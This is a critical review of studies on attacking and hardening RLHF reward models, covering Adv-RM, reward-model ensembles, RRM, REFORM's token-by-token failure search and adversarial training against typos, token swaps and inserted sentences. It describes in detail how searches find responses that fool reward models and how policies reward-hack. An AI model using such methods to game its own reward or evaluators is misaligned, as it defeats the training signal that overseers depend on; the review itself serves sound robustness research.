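A large gap between two reward models' scores shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. Bukharin and colleagues tested whether such disagreement indicates a low-quality response, using a gold reward model as the measure of quality. They trained two reward models on the gold model's labels with different random seeds, then compared their disagreement with the gold score. For ordinary responses the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was almost unrelated to quality. For responses from the attacking policy it was −0.70, so disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in the gold score.

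Some of this increase may come from the wider range of disagreement among the attacker's responses, which tends to strengthen a correlation. Even so, disagreement is useful for finding bad responses when it is extreme, though it is mostly noise at ordinary levels.

Older results also suggest caution about ordinary disagreement between reward models. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained groups of reward models on labels from another reward model, which gave them the correct probability for every comparison. The rank correlation between a group's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. In a separate test on human labels, requesting labels for the comparisons with the most disagreement worked no better than choosing comparisons at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they all started from the same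 pretrained language model.

Reward models also disagree on ordinary response pairs. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes ten reward models trained under identical conditions whose scores varied substantially on RewardBench pairs. Some of this variation came from one model scoring everything higher than another, but the models also disagreed about which response was better.

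### Attacks on three leading reward models

The simulated attacks used reward models with 8 billion parameters, trained on labels from the gold model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a much larger NVIDIA model. Under the strict criterion, an attack succeeds if the target scores the response above the average ordinary response and the gold score is more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM met this criterion on 93% of the training prompts and all of the test prompts. A policy optimized against the target for three times longer than was useful met it on less than 3% of either set. That policy's responses were often good, with small quirks such as too much formatting. TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, never met the criterion.

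Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three of the best reward models of the time. The table gives the share of attacks that each kind of judge confirmed and a typical failure. The RewardBench scores come from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024).

| Target | RewardBench | Human raters | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 100% | 99% | 99% | The response repeats the prompt |
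| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 94.1 | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 79% | 76% | 82% | No punctuation |

Four human annotators rated about 50 pairs for each method without knowing which attack had produced them, and could call two responses equally good. The standard errors for the two lower human figures are 5 to 6 points. The 100% figure is still compatible with a true rate of about 94%, since it rests on 50 attempts, although the formula gives it a standard error of zero. By the same ratings, the over-optimized policies succeeded 18% to 24% of the time and TextFooler 13% to 20%.

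These large effects are the study's best evidence about human judgment. People's judgments of these responses clearly differed from the scores given by three top reward models. A high RewardBench score gave little protection against this problem. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward ranked first among more than 140 models on RewardBench in October 2024, but it still gave high scores to text containing gibberish.

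The two LLM judges were less reliable than they may appear in the table. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, while people confirmed 83%. Bukharin and colleagues point out that adversarial responses may also mislead LLM judges, which would make the judges understate the success rate. But DeepSeek-R1 overstated the success rate of the synonym attacks on the Skywork model, counting 56% as successes while people counted 20%. The study's policy experiments also use both judges, but have no human ratings to check them against.

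Attacks found on one model seldom worked on another, with weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. The method partly explains this, because the attacker was trained to avoid responses that a comparison model scores well. The comparison model was the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron for attacks on Skywork and on the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, and an unpublished model for attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron itself. The low transfer is therefore weak evidence that different reward models have different failures.

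Adv-RM's attacker also searches only natural-language responses. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) showed that a newer reward model, ranked first on RewardBench 2, still scores gibberish above good reference answers.

### Retraining the reward model

The study trained a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters rather than retraining any of the three leading models. It first trained this model on the HelpSteer2-Preference data, which contains 6,766 human-labelled training pairs, and then trained new versions with adversarial pairs added. Adding 1,000 pairs enlarges that training set by about 15%.

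Attacks on the new reward models succeeded less often after each round and no longer worked after two. The training clearly repaired the failures this attacker could find. How much else the training repaired is less clear, because an attack can also fail when its search gets stuck. Another starting model or comparison model might have led the attacker to other failures.

In the simulated setting, about 1,000 adversarial pairs led to the best policies, and adding more made the policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues think the attacks are too similar to one another, so the reward model overfits to them. In the experiments with human-labelled data, a third round of attack and retraining added very little.

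Some of the added labels may also have been wrong, since nobody rated the pairs that went into training. When people judged attacks on two leading models, they preferred the adversarial response or saw no clear difference in 17% of cases for one model and 21% for the other. If the attacks on the smaller model were similar, about 200 of every 1,000 new pairs would have taught it a preference that people don't hold. The number could be much lower, since nearly all the attacks on small reward models succeeded in the simulation.

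### Whether the retrained model agrees better with people

RewardBench is the only test of the retrained reward model on ordinary pairs.

| RewardBench section | Pairs | Conventional training | Adv-RM | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 97.21 | 96.09 | −1.12 |
| Chat-Hard | 456 | 61.18 | 64.04 | +2.86 |
| Safety | 740 | 85.41 | 85.14 | −0.27 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 89.38 | 90.70 | +1.32 |
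| Overall | 2,985 | 83.29 | 83.99 | +0.70 |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the four sections, so Chat-Hard's 2.86-point gain raises it by 0.72 points. The changes in the other sections nearly cancel out. The overall gain therefore comes from 13 more correct answers among the 456 Chat-Hard pairs. The model got four more pairs wrong in Chat and two more in Safety.

With the section sizes that Lambert and colleagues give, an overall score of 83 has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the gain is about one standard error. The Chat-Hard result could be somewhat stronger than this suggests because both models were scored on the same pairs. Its net gain of 13 pairs exceeds two standard errors if the models disagreed on fewer than about 42 pairs, but is only 1.3 standard errors if they disagreed on 100. The paper does not report how many pairs they disagreed on.

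Thirteen pairs are too few to establish a real improvement on Chat-Hard, but such an improvement would suggest that a reward model can learn something more general from Adv-RM's pairs than the failures they contain. About 70% of Chat-Hard's pairs come from the adversarial parts of LLMBar, a test set for exposing weaknesses in LLM judges. Many of the wrong answers there are well-written responses to a slightly different prompt, which don't look much like the gibberish or missing punctuation in Adv-RM's pairs.

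The researchers also used RewardBench to choose which version of each reward model to keep, so it is no longer a held-out test here. They tried four learning rates and tested the model every 10 steps. With batches of 128 pairs, one pass through the original training set takes 53 steps, which gives five versions for each learning rate and 20 in all. With Adv-RM's 1,000 extra pairs, the pass takes 61 steps, which gives 24 versions. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result for both kinds of training. Having four more versions to choose from favours Adv-RM, though probably only slightly, since versions from the same run tend to score alike.

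Accuracy on the HelpSteer2-Preference validation set, which has 352 pairs with human labels, would have been a better test, but the Adv-RM paper doesn't report it. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments for most pairs and removed those where the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear overall preference, so the labels are less noisy than most. With only 352 pairs, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of 2.4 points, so the test could have detected a large loss of agreement but not a change of one point. The Chatbot Arena votes in PPE would have given a much more precise estimate.

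The human ratings can't fill this gap because they cover attacks on other reward models. They make it plausible that the retrained model now agrees with people about one class of very bad responses. For the ordinary response pairs that make up most test sets, the evidence is a change in RewardBench score too small to distinguish from zero.

### Policies trained on the new reward model

The effect on policy training was much clearer. In the simulated setting, Bukharin and colleagues trained policies on each reward model and tracked their gold scores over three random seeds. Policies trained with Adv-RM showed little reward hacking and did not become much more verbose, but their best gold score was only slightly higher than that of the conventional policies. Most of the benefit came later in training, when the conventional policies were getting worse and the Adv-RM policies were not.

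The experiments with human-labelled training data gave similar results. The two LLM judges and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored the policies' responses to 128 held-out prompts. Policies trained with Adv-RM stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained with conventional reward models.

The usefulness of Adv-RM depends on whether developers know when to stop conventional training, which produced its best policy after about 50 steps in the simulation and 80 steps with human-labelled data. A developer who stopped there would gain little from Adv-RM. Developers can't tell when to stop from the reward model's own score, but they could ask an LLM judge to check the policy every few steps, which would provide some of the same benefit with fewer resources.

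Another problem is that the measurements rely partly on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, one of the three models that Adv-RM attacked successfully. It was the gold model in the simulation and one of the judges in the other experiments. It can give high scores to long responses containing gibberish, so its scores might not reveal that a policy is drifting towards such text. This is less likely because the policies did not train against this model directly, and the agreement among three different judges is also reassuring. But human ratings of even a few hundred responses would have been better evidence.

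Adv-RM takes about three times as much computing as conventional RLHF (672 GPU hours versus 224). Conventional training uses 32 hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each attack run takes another 192 hours. The total for Adv-RM matches two attack runs, three reward models and one final policy. Human labels for 1,000 pairs would also have cost money, but would have removed the doubt about which added labels are right.

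### Ensembles and RRM

Developers can also use disagreement between reward models without adversarial training. They train several reward models, called an ensemble, and optimize the policy against a combination of their scores. If the models make different mistakes, it is harder for the policy to exploit all of them at once.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

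$$R = \bar R-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i-\bar R)^2 .$$

If three reward models score a response 4, 2 and 0, the average is 2 and the lowest score is 0. With $\lambda=0.5$, the penalized score is 0.67. A response that all three models score 2 gets a 2 under every rule.

Their experiments used a gold reward model, and in some runs they reversed a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement between people. With ensembles of five small reward models, the gold score did not fall under either cautious rule, even in best-of-n selection from as many as 12,500 responses. The final gold score was about 30% higher than with single reward models, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were reversed. In PPO, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to keep the score from falling. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the policy noticeably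 worse.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. The team pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time.

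Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked best. When the largest of these reward models selected summaries, another reward model scored these above the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for an average single model. Reinforcement learning still sometimes led to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar result on school mathematics problems, where answers are easy to check. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but in long training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

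Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with two ensemble methods, one that uses the average reward and one that subtracts the standard deviation from that average. In the simulation, Adv-RM's policies did as well as or better than both, and with human-labelled data their training was the most stable. The near-zero correlation for ordinary responses may explain why subtracting the standard deviation does less well, since this lowers the reward of many responses with nothing wrong with them. Adv-RM uses disagreement only to find extreme cases, and the policy then trains on a single reward model.

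The other main method compared with Adv-RM was RRM, which adds training pairs made with responses to other prompts. RRM doesn't require a search for attacks and was a strong competitor, but training with Adv-RM was still much more stable. Developers could use both methods, since they add different data.

Adding pairs with RRM's mismatched responses made policy training more stable, even though none of these responses succeeded when the researchers used them as attacks in the simulation. This is a little surprising, because the reward model already scored such responses low, so adding them should have had little effect. A response therefore doesn't have to mislead the current reward model to be useful in training, and a high attack success rate may not be the best guide to which responses to add.

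### Failures that both reward models share

Adv-RM can't find a bad response if both of its reward models score it highly. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of it. Suppose that the score from model $j$ is the true quality $q$ plus an error $c$ that all the models share and an error $u_j$ of its own. If the errors are independent and each model's own error has variance $\sigma_u^2$, then for $J$ models

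$$\text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\sigma_u^2,\qquad \text{error variance of the average}=\sigma_c^2+\frac{\sigma_u^2}{J}.$$

The shared error appears only in the second expression. For two models with a shared error variance of 1 and an individual error variance of 0.2, the expected disagreement is 0.1 and the error variance of their average is 1.1. With no shared error and an individual error variance of 2, the expected disagreement rises to 1, but the error variance of the average falls slightly, to 1.

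The proof is that adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires information beyond the scores, such as a human judgment or an answer key.

The two reward models in each Adv-RM pair probably share many errors. In the simulation, both had the same pretraining and the same training data, differing only in its order. The attack on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward for comparison, and NVIDIA trained both on judgments of the same responses, from HelpSteer2.

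Eisenstein and colleagues found errors that even their most varied ensembles shared. In training for helpfulness, the share of responses written as lists rose from about 8% in the human preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source text. In training for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was little disagreement for a penalty or an attacker like Adv-RM's to detect.

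## REFORM: training against failures the reward model helps to find

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) introduced REFORM in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*. The method searches for bad responses with high scores and good responses with low scores, without using a second reward model. Adv-RM searches only for bad responses with high scores, and needs a second reward model to tell whether they are bad. A later version of the REFORM paper, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, appeared at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026. Retraining with REFORM made reward models less sensitive to misspellings, repetition and added length. The study also tested the retrained models on pairs with human labels, which the Adv-RM study did not do. Accuracy on these pairs fell by amounts too small to distinguish from zero.

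### What counts as a failure

Each pair in the training data has a preferred response $y_+$ and a rejected response $y_-$. REFORM generates a new response to the same prompt, meant to be as good as the preferred one ($y'_+$) or as bad as the rejected one ($y'_-$). The new response is a failure of the reward model if it meets two conditions. It must clearly belong to its class, preferred or rejected, and the reward model must score it against that class:

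$$r(x,y'_+)<r(x,y_-)\qquad\text{or}\qquad r(x,y_+)<r(x,y'_-).$$

In one of the study's examples, the prompt asks how to attack a bank's computers and profit from the panic. Both original answers comply, and the reward model scored them 3.28 and 2.08. REFORM generated a refusal with erratic spelling and capitals ("CybeaR AttaCK"), which scored −1.21. A refusal is the better response by the usual standards of harmlessness, so the reward model was wrong to score it below both original answers.

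A reward model that scores bad responses too high encourages reward hacking, and one that scores good responses too low teaches the policy to avoid them.

### Searching one token at a time

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To find a good response with a low score, Pathmanathan and Huang start with a policy trained to write the kind of response people preferred. At each step they take the policy's five most probable next tokens, add each in turn to the unfinished response, and let the reward model score the five results. They choose the token $v$ that minimizes

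$$r(x,[y_{<i},v])-\alpha\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, $\pi$ is the policy and $\alpha$ sets the weight on fluency. (The 2025 paper prints a plus sign, which would favour improbable tokens. The workshop version of *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* has the minus sign.)

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1. A token with a probability of 0.5 that leaves the score at 1 gets a total of $1+0.69=1.69$. A token with a probability of 0.1 that lowers the score to 0 gets $0+2.30=2.30$ and loses. If it lowered the score to −1, its total would be 1.30 and it would win. The reward model learned from complete responses, so its scores for unfinished text are rough, but earlier work found them good enough for steering.

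The published code follows the formula loosely. It converts the reward scores and probabilities of the five candidate tokens into shares, adds each token's two shares, and draws a token at random with odds based on the sums. At the default settings, even a token with by far the highest probability and reward score has at most an 88% chance of being selected. In the middle of a word the other candidates are usually wrong, which may be why so many of the examples contain misspellings.

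To find bad responses with high scores, the search picks tokens that raise the score. It can't use the same policy for this, because that policy mostly proposes tokens that lead to good responses, which should score highly. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore train another policy on the same data with the preferred and rejected labels swapped. On safety data, such a policy tends to comply with harmful requests, and the search looks for harmful answers that the reward model scores highly. For a prompt about how to make a partner feel inferior, the original answers both advised against it and scored 0.50 and 0.03. A rambling new answer that recommended sarcasm, humiliation and physical abuse scored 4.16.

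The search needs no list of suspected weaknesses, so it can find failures that are specific to one model. With a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 14B, a language model developed in China, it found refusals written in Chinese that scored below harmful answers in English. It didn't find this weakness in the reward model built on Mistral 7B, a smaller language model developed in France.

Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with two simpler methods, which ask a language model either to change a response at random or to change one attribute of it, such as clarity. Both methods could find bad responses with high scores, but they largely failed to find good responses with low scores. REFORM found both kinds of response, though its coverage of the bad ones was incomplete.

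### Retraining on failures from 5% of the data

REFORM looks for failures only on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, those the reward model orders correctly by the widest margins. This choice is surprising because such pairs have little effect on further training. Pathmanathan and Huang justify it with their own earlier research on data poisoning, where low-loss pairs strongly influenced what a reward model learned. A failure on one of these pairs is also necessarily large, because the new response's score must differ from the original's by more than the gap between the two original responses. But Pathmanathan and Huang report no comparison with a random 5% of pairs, so it isn't clear how much the selection helps.

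REFORM turns each failure into a new training pair. A good response with a low score replaces the preferred response in the original pair, and a bad response with a high score replaces the rejected one. The researchers discard new responses that the reward model already scores correctly, then train a new model from scratch on the old and new pairs.

They did this with two datasets. Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, and BeaverTails, a safety dataset from Peking University, grew from 73,907 to 81,297. Both increases are 10%, or two new pairs for every pair selected. The reported sizes are probably upper limits, because reaching them would require every search to succeed in both directions, and the study's coverage results contradict that.

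Training from scratch was essential. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead continued training the existing BeaverTails model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy on human-labelled test pairs fell from 68.75% to 51.51%, about chance. With a penalty for changes to the model's internal representations, accuracy was still only 52.32%. These are by far the largest changes in agreement with people in the study. Razin and colleagues saw a smaller drop when they left out the ordinary pairs.

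### Tests with altered responses

To test the retrained models, the researchers asked Llama 3 70B to alter preferred responses from the test data in four ways: lengthening them, capitalizing harmful words, repeating harmful words and misspelling harmful words. They left the rejected responses alone and measured how far the reward model's accuracy fell, as a percentage of its accuracy on unaltered pairs. A drop from 68% to 34%, for example, would be a 50% fall.

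REFORM reduced the fall for every alteration except capitals, where robustness declined slightly. The ACL paper reports an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45% across the Mistral and Qwen models. This appears to be a relative reduction in the fall, in which case a fall of 40% would shrink to roughly 24%.

The 2025 paper also reports that REFORM was more robust than RRM. RRM's training sets were eight times the size of the originals, with 340,296 pairs for the Anthropic data and 591,256 for BeaverTails. REFORM therefore trains on far fewer extra pairs. However, it generates each new response token by token, with five reward scores per token, while RRM reuses responses to other prompts. The comparison leaves out RRM's accuracy on unaltered pairs, so it doesn't show which method agrees better with people.

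These tests show some transfer, because the training pairs came from a search and not from the four alterations. But the training and test examples are fairly similar. Pathmanathan and Huang describe some of the failures they found as verbose, misspelled or oddly capitalized.

A more serious problem is that a reward model can pass these tests by liking the alterations. The paper prints the scores for three examples. (The heading over the last column of scores reads "Rejected Reward", but the other column matches the original model's scores elsewhere in the paper, so the last column must belong to the retrained model.)

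| Alteration | Reward model | Preferred response | Rejected response | Altered preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added length | Original | 4.63 | 4.50 | −15.44 |
| Added length | REFORM | 3.81 | 2.44 | 4.53 |
| Capitals | Original | 1.71 | 1.45 | −0.34 |
| Capitals | REFORM | 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.47 |
| Repetition | Original | 3.28 | 2.08 | −8.38 |
| Repetition | REFORM | 3.39 | 2.84 | 8.75 |

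The original model overreacted to the added length and the repetition. The retrained model made the opposite mistake and scored both altered responses above the clean originals, by more than five points for repetition. People are unlikely to prefer an answer because it repeats "panic" and "cyberattack". In the example with added length, the question and the answer merge into one rambling, unfinished sentence, and many people would probably prefer the short rejected answer. Both results still count as successes in the test. With capitals, the retrained model came closer to the intended order but still got it wrong.

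Three examples are too few to show how often this happens. Altering the rejected responses as well would have helped, because a reward model that gives repetition higher scores would then lose accuracy. Counting how often an altered response scores higher than its own original would also have helped.

### Accuracy on human-labelled pairs

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the Mistral reward models' agreement with people on 512 unaltered pairs from each dataset's test split. Accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on the Anthropic data, or about three fewer correct pairs, and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails, or about nine fewer.

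Each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 2 points. The paper doesn't report how many pairs only one of the two models got right, but a net loss of nine pairs would exceed two standard errors only if there were 20 or fewer such pairs, which is unlikely for two models trained separately.

The researchers conclude that REFORM lowers accuracy only minimally. The data are consistent with that, but also with a real loss of several points or a small gain. A more precise test would have been easy to run because it needs no new human labels, and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data alone has about 12 times as many test pairs. Even a larger test would miss most of the benefit on altered responses, since few ordinary responses contain deliberately repeated or misspelled harmful words.

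### Policies trained with REFORM

The researchers used the reward models to improve policies through best-of-16 selection, PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without scoring its responses during training. To make the pairs for DPO, they generated two responses to each prompt with the starting policy and used the reward model to label the better one.

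Gemini 2.5, a Google language model, rated the responses instead of people, from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance with a harmful request. On BeaverTails, REFORM's policies received slightly better ratings than the conventional ones under all three methods. The study used the text's predictability under GPT-2, a much older language model, as a measure of readability, and it was about the same for both sets of policies. The diversity of responses changed little. With PPO, variety of wording rose slightly and variety of meaning fell slightly, while with DPO both fell slightly. When the workshop version repeated the best-of-n and DPO experiments with the Qwen reward model, harmfulness ratings again improved and diversity stayed the same.

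The study calls Gemini's ratings "utility", but they measure only harmlessness. Gemini rates responses under the instruction that the policy should not comply with the request, whatever it is, so a policy that refused everything would get a perfect rating. For a prompt asking what crack cocaine is, the original reward model scored a factual answer −19.6, while the retrained model scored it 6.1. Most people would probably see the higher score as an improvement, but under Gemini's instructions, answering a legitimate question earns no credit.

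That example comes from the responses that the reward models rejected when they labelled the DPO pairs. The retrained model gave fewer extremely low scores. Pathmanathan and Huang read some of the affected responses and concluded that the original model had penalized many of them for irrelevant features. In another example, the original model gave −11.8 to a refusal to help manipulate public records, and the retrained model gave it 5.7. The score for instructions for robbing a gas station stayed negative, at −4.75. This is promising evidence that the retrained model relies less on misleading features, but it consists only of the researchers' own reading and four printed examples.

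The policy experiments also provide little evidence about reward hacking in long training, because best-of-16 selection applies only mild optimization pressure and the researchers stopped PPO early. They acknowledge that a reward model that tolerates messy text might be expected to produce messy policies. They answer that readability should come mainly from the starting policy, which writes clean text, and that the trained policy stays close to it. A policy trained for longer with a weak KL penalty could drift further, and a reward model that gives extra points for repetition would then be risky.

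### Who checked the generated responses

Pathmanathan and Huang did not ask people whether the new training pairs were in the right order. The method keeps a response if the reward model's score contradicts the response's intended class, but it relies on the policy to write a response that belongs to that class. They used Gemini to measure how often the policy did so, but not to remove pairs from training. Selecting responses for surprising scores can also select wrong labels, as it can in other automatic methods.

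Gemini's check compares how harmful the new response is with how harmful the original was. This works badly when the original preferred response was harmful, as in the bank example. A refusal would count as a poor match because it is far from that response on the harmfulness scale, even though it is plainly safer. A 2023 study by Qi and colleagues found that the rubric agrees with human evaluation, but the rubric was designed to rate harm, and people also care whether a response is useful and readable.

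The difference matters for several of the printed failures. One prompt asks for something to put in a person's shampoo as a prank, and the rejected answer suggests dirt or cat litter. REFORM's supposedly better response is a long, garbled refusal that apologizes for any offence. People would disagree about which is better. Another failure is a Chinese reply to an English question about loan fraud, which ends up repeating the word for "ring". It is less harmful than the rejected answer but useless to the person who asked. Training on such pairs leads the reward model to score refusal above clarity, and also using Gemini to rate the finished policies would not reveal the problem.

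The researchers concede that REFORM can't generate every possible failure. Considering ten or more candidate tokens at each step instead of five uncovered more bad responses with high scores but made the text less readable, so they kept five. They also acknowledge that the method finds examples of failure without explaining them, and that the retrained model isn't robust to all rewording. They suggest that guarantees would require working on the model's internal representations rather than on text.

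The REFORM paper leaves out human labelling because of its cost and recommends adding it later. Even a small sample would be informative. If people checked 200 of the roughly 4,250 pairs added to the Anthropic data and found 10% in the wrong order, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points.

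## Training against typos, token swaps and inserted sentences

Tamber and colleagues at the University of Waterloo (February 2026) tested adversarially trained reward models on far more human judgments than the REFORM study did, and attacked them in ways their training did not cover. Fewer attacks succeeded after adversarial training, but one kind still worked almost every time. Agreement with the crowd votes in PPE changed by less than a point.

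The study covers reward models, retrievers (which find passages relevant to a search query) and rerankers (which sort those passages). All three score text, and an attack succeeds if it makes a worse text outscore a better one, so the researchers could use nearly the same attacks and training methods on each. They built reward models from two Llama chat models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which people annotated, and from a Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs drawn from existing datasets.

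### Four kinds of training

The simplest method makes a small edit to each response in the training data, by inserting, deleting or swapping characters or by duplicating, deleting or swapping words.

Another method, HotFlip, replaces one token with another that is likely to raise the score. A language model represents each token as a vector, and the gradient $g$ of the score shows how the score would respond to a small change in that vector. Replacing a token with vector $e$ by one with vector $e'$ should change the score by about $g\cdot(e'-e)$. If $g=(2,-1)$ and $e'-e=(0.3,-0.2)$, the estimated rise is 0.8. HotFlip is fast because one gradient gives estimates for every possible replacement, but it requires access to the model's parameters.

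Another method, adapted from adversarial training for image classifiers, shifts the vectors directly without changing any words. It starts from a small random shift to the vectors of the prompt and both responses, takes one step in the direction that most increases the loss, and keeps the total shift within a radius $\epsilon$. The reward model then trains on the ordinary loss plus the loss under the shift. The shifted vectors usually match no real token, so it isn't obvious that this helps against attacks made of actual text.

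The last method inserts an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia or from a collection of web passages. The researchers used different sentences for training and testing. (They also tried training on paraphrases, which gave little protection.)

For edits, token swaps and inserted sentences, the method adds the squared penalty described earlier, multiplied by a weight $w$, to the ordinary loss. If an inserted sentence raises a response's score from 1.0 to 1.5, the penalty is $0.25w$. The method applies the penalty to both preferred and rejected responses and needs no new human labels.

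This approach needs no attacking policy because all the changes happen during ordinary training. Training the 3-billion-parameter model with all four methods took about 36 GPU hours. Each attacking policy in Adv-RM took 192 hours, but for a larger model.

### How the researchers set the training strength

Tamber and colleagues tried a range of values for $w$ and $\epsilon$. For the medium strength, they chose the value that gave the lowest ordinary loss on held-out pairs from the training collections. They also chose a weaker and a stronger value, and with either one the reward model still had a lower loss than one without adversarial training. For simple edits, the three weights were 1/128, 1/2 and 32, so the penalty in the example above would be 0.002, 0.125 or 8.

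The 3-billion-parameter reward model had a held-out loss of 0.184 with ordinary training and 0.173 to 0.176 with each of the four methods at medium strength. The researchers take this as a sign that adversarial training can improve ordinary performance as well as robustness. But they chose the strengths partly because the loss was lower there, so the result shows only that the loss is lower at some strengths. Loss can also fall without the model agreeing better with people. If a model scores the rejected response 3 points above the preferred one instead of 4, its loss on that pair falls from 4.02 to 3.05, but its accuracy doesn't change. The votes in PPE are a better test because the researchers did not use them to choose the strengths.

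They also trained combined models with all four methods. The vector shifts apply to every token, but to save computing, each response gets only one randomly chosen change from the other three methods.

### The attacks and how well protection transferred

The researchers attacked the models with 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one right response and three wrong ones. They used only prompts on which every model in the comparison scored the right response highest before the attack. An automatic search then changed each wrong response step by step, keeping the highest-scoring versions, until a version outscored the right response or the search reached 512 steps.

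This search had three versions. One used simple edits and another used gradient-guided token swaps, both of which also appeared in training. The third swapped in words that a separate language model suggested to fit the surrounding text. None of the training methods used this kind of swap, so the third version is the clearest test of transfer.

In the test with inserted sentences, the researchers added random sentences to the right response, without searching for effective ones, and counted any rise in its score as a success. The low success rates in this test therefore can't be compared with those in the other three.

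The table gives attack success rates for the 3-billion-parameter model, with every method at medium strength.

| Training | Simple edits | Token swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Token swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Vector shifts | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
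| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| All four combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The standard error of these rates is about 3 to 5 points in the middle of the range, depending on how correlated the results are for the three wrong responses to each prompt. Combined training lowered the success rates for simple edits and token swaps by about 31 points each, far more than the standard error. For plausible word swaps, the success rate fell from 99.3% to 97.0%, or from 298 to 291 of the 300 attacks.

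Training against one type of edit protected unevenly against the others. Training against token swaps lowered the success rate of simple edits by about 20 points, but training against simple edits lowered that of token swaps by only about 7. Training on inserted sentences almost eliminated the success of insertions and had a small effect on the other edits. Training with vector shifts gave little protection against any of them. After vector-shift training at the weak and strong settings, inserted sentences raised the score about 4% of the time, compared with 2.33% after ordinary training. That increase may be due to chance, since a single prompt on which every insertion raises the score adds one point to the rate.

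Transfer was worse for the search models. Rerankers trained on inserted sentences became slightly more vulnerable to simple edits and token swaps, and those trained on simple edits became slightly more vulnerable to inserted sentences. Of the three kinds of model, reward models gave the most encouraging results.

Stronger training reduced attack success further. At high strength, training against token swaps alone cut the success rates to 30.3% for simple edits, 42.0% for token swaps and 89.7% for plausible word swaps, all lower than for the combined model at medium strength. That model's accuracy on the PPE votes was 61.1%, compared with 61.3% after ordinary training. The paper doesn't report attacks on the combined model at high strength or on any of its own 8-billion-parameter models.

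Some of the successful attacks may not have been real failures. With up to 512 steps, a search can rewrite much of a response and change its meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks how to build a generator of racial slurs, and the rejected response gives instructions. After 195 plausible word swaps, the response ends with a statement that such content is illegal. It is still much worse than the clear refusal it outscored, but the swaps moved it towards a refusal, which should raise its score. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in a test of single swaps, where many of the replacements may have been legitimate. No one rated the attacked responses, so it isn't clear how much of the 97% reflects real improvements.

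### Why a small attack budget is misleading

An attack budget is the amount of searching an attacker can do. Suppose a wrong response scores 3 points below the right one and each step of the search gains 0.03 points. The attack succeeds after 100 steps. If training reduces the gain to 0.01 points, the attack needs 300 steps. Training would then appear to cut the success rate from 100% to zero in a test with a budget of 128 steps, but would leave it at 100% in a test with a budget of 512.

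Tamber and colleagues found a milder version of this with a retriever, which they attacked using simple edits.

| Training of the retriever | Up to 128 steps, 64 versions per step | Up to 512 steps, 256 versions per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Simple edits, strong | 9.3% | 78.0% |

With the small budget, training appears to prevent 87% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. With the large one, it prevents 22%.

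The researchers did not repeat this comparison with reward models, but the number of steps suggests that the same thing happens there. With failed attacks counted as 512 steps, the average for simple edits rose from 98 to 276 after combined training. Successful attacks alone took about 68 steps before training and 136 after. So the combined training made attacks slower as well as less likely to succeed, and a longer search would probably have raised the 62.7% success rate.

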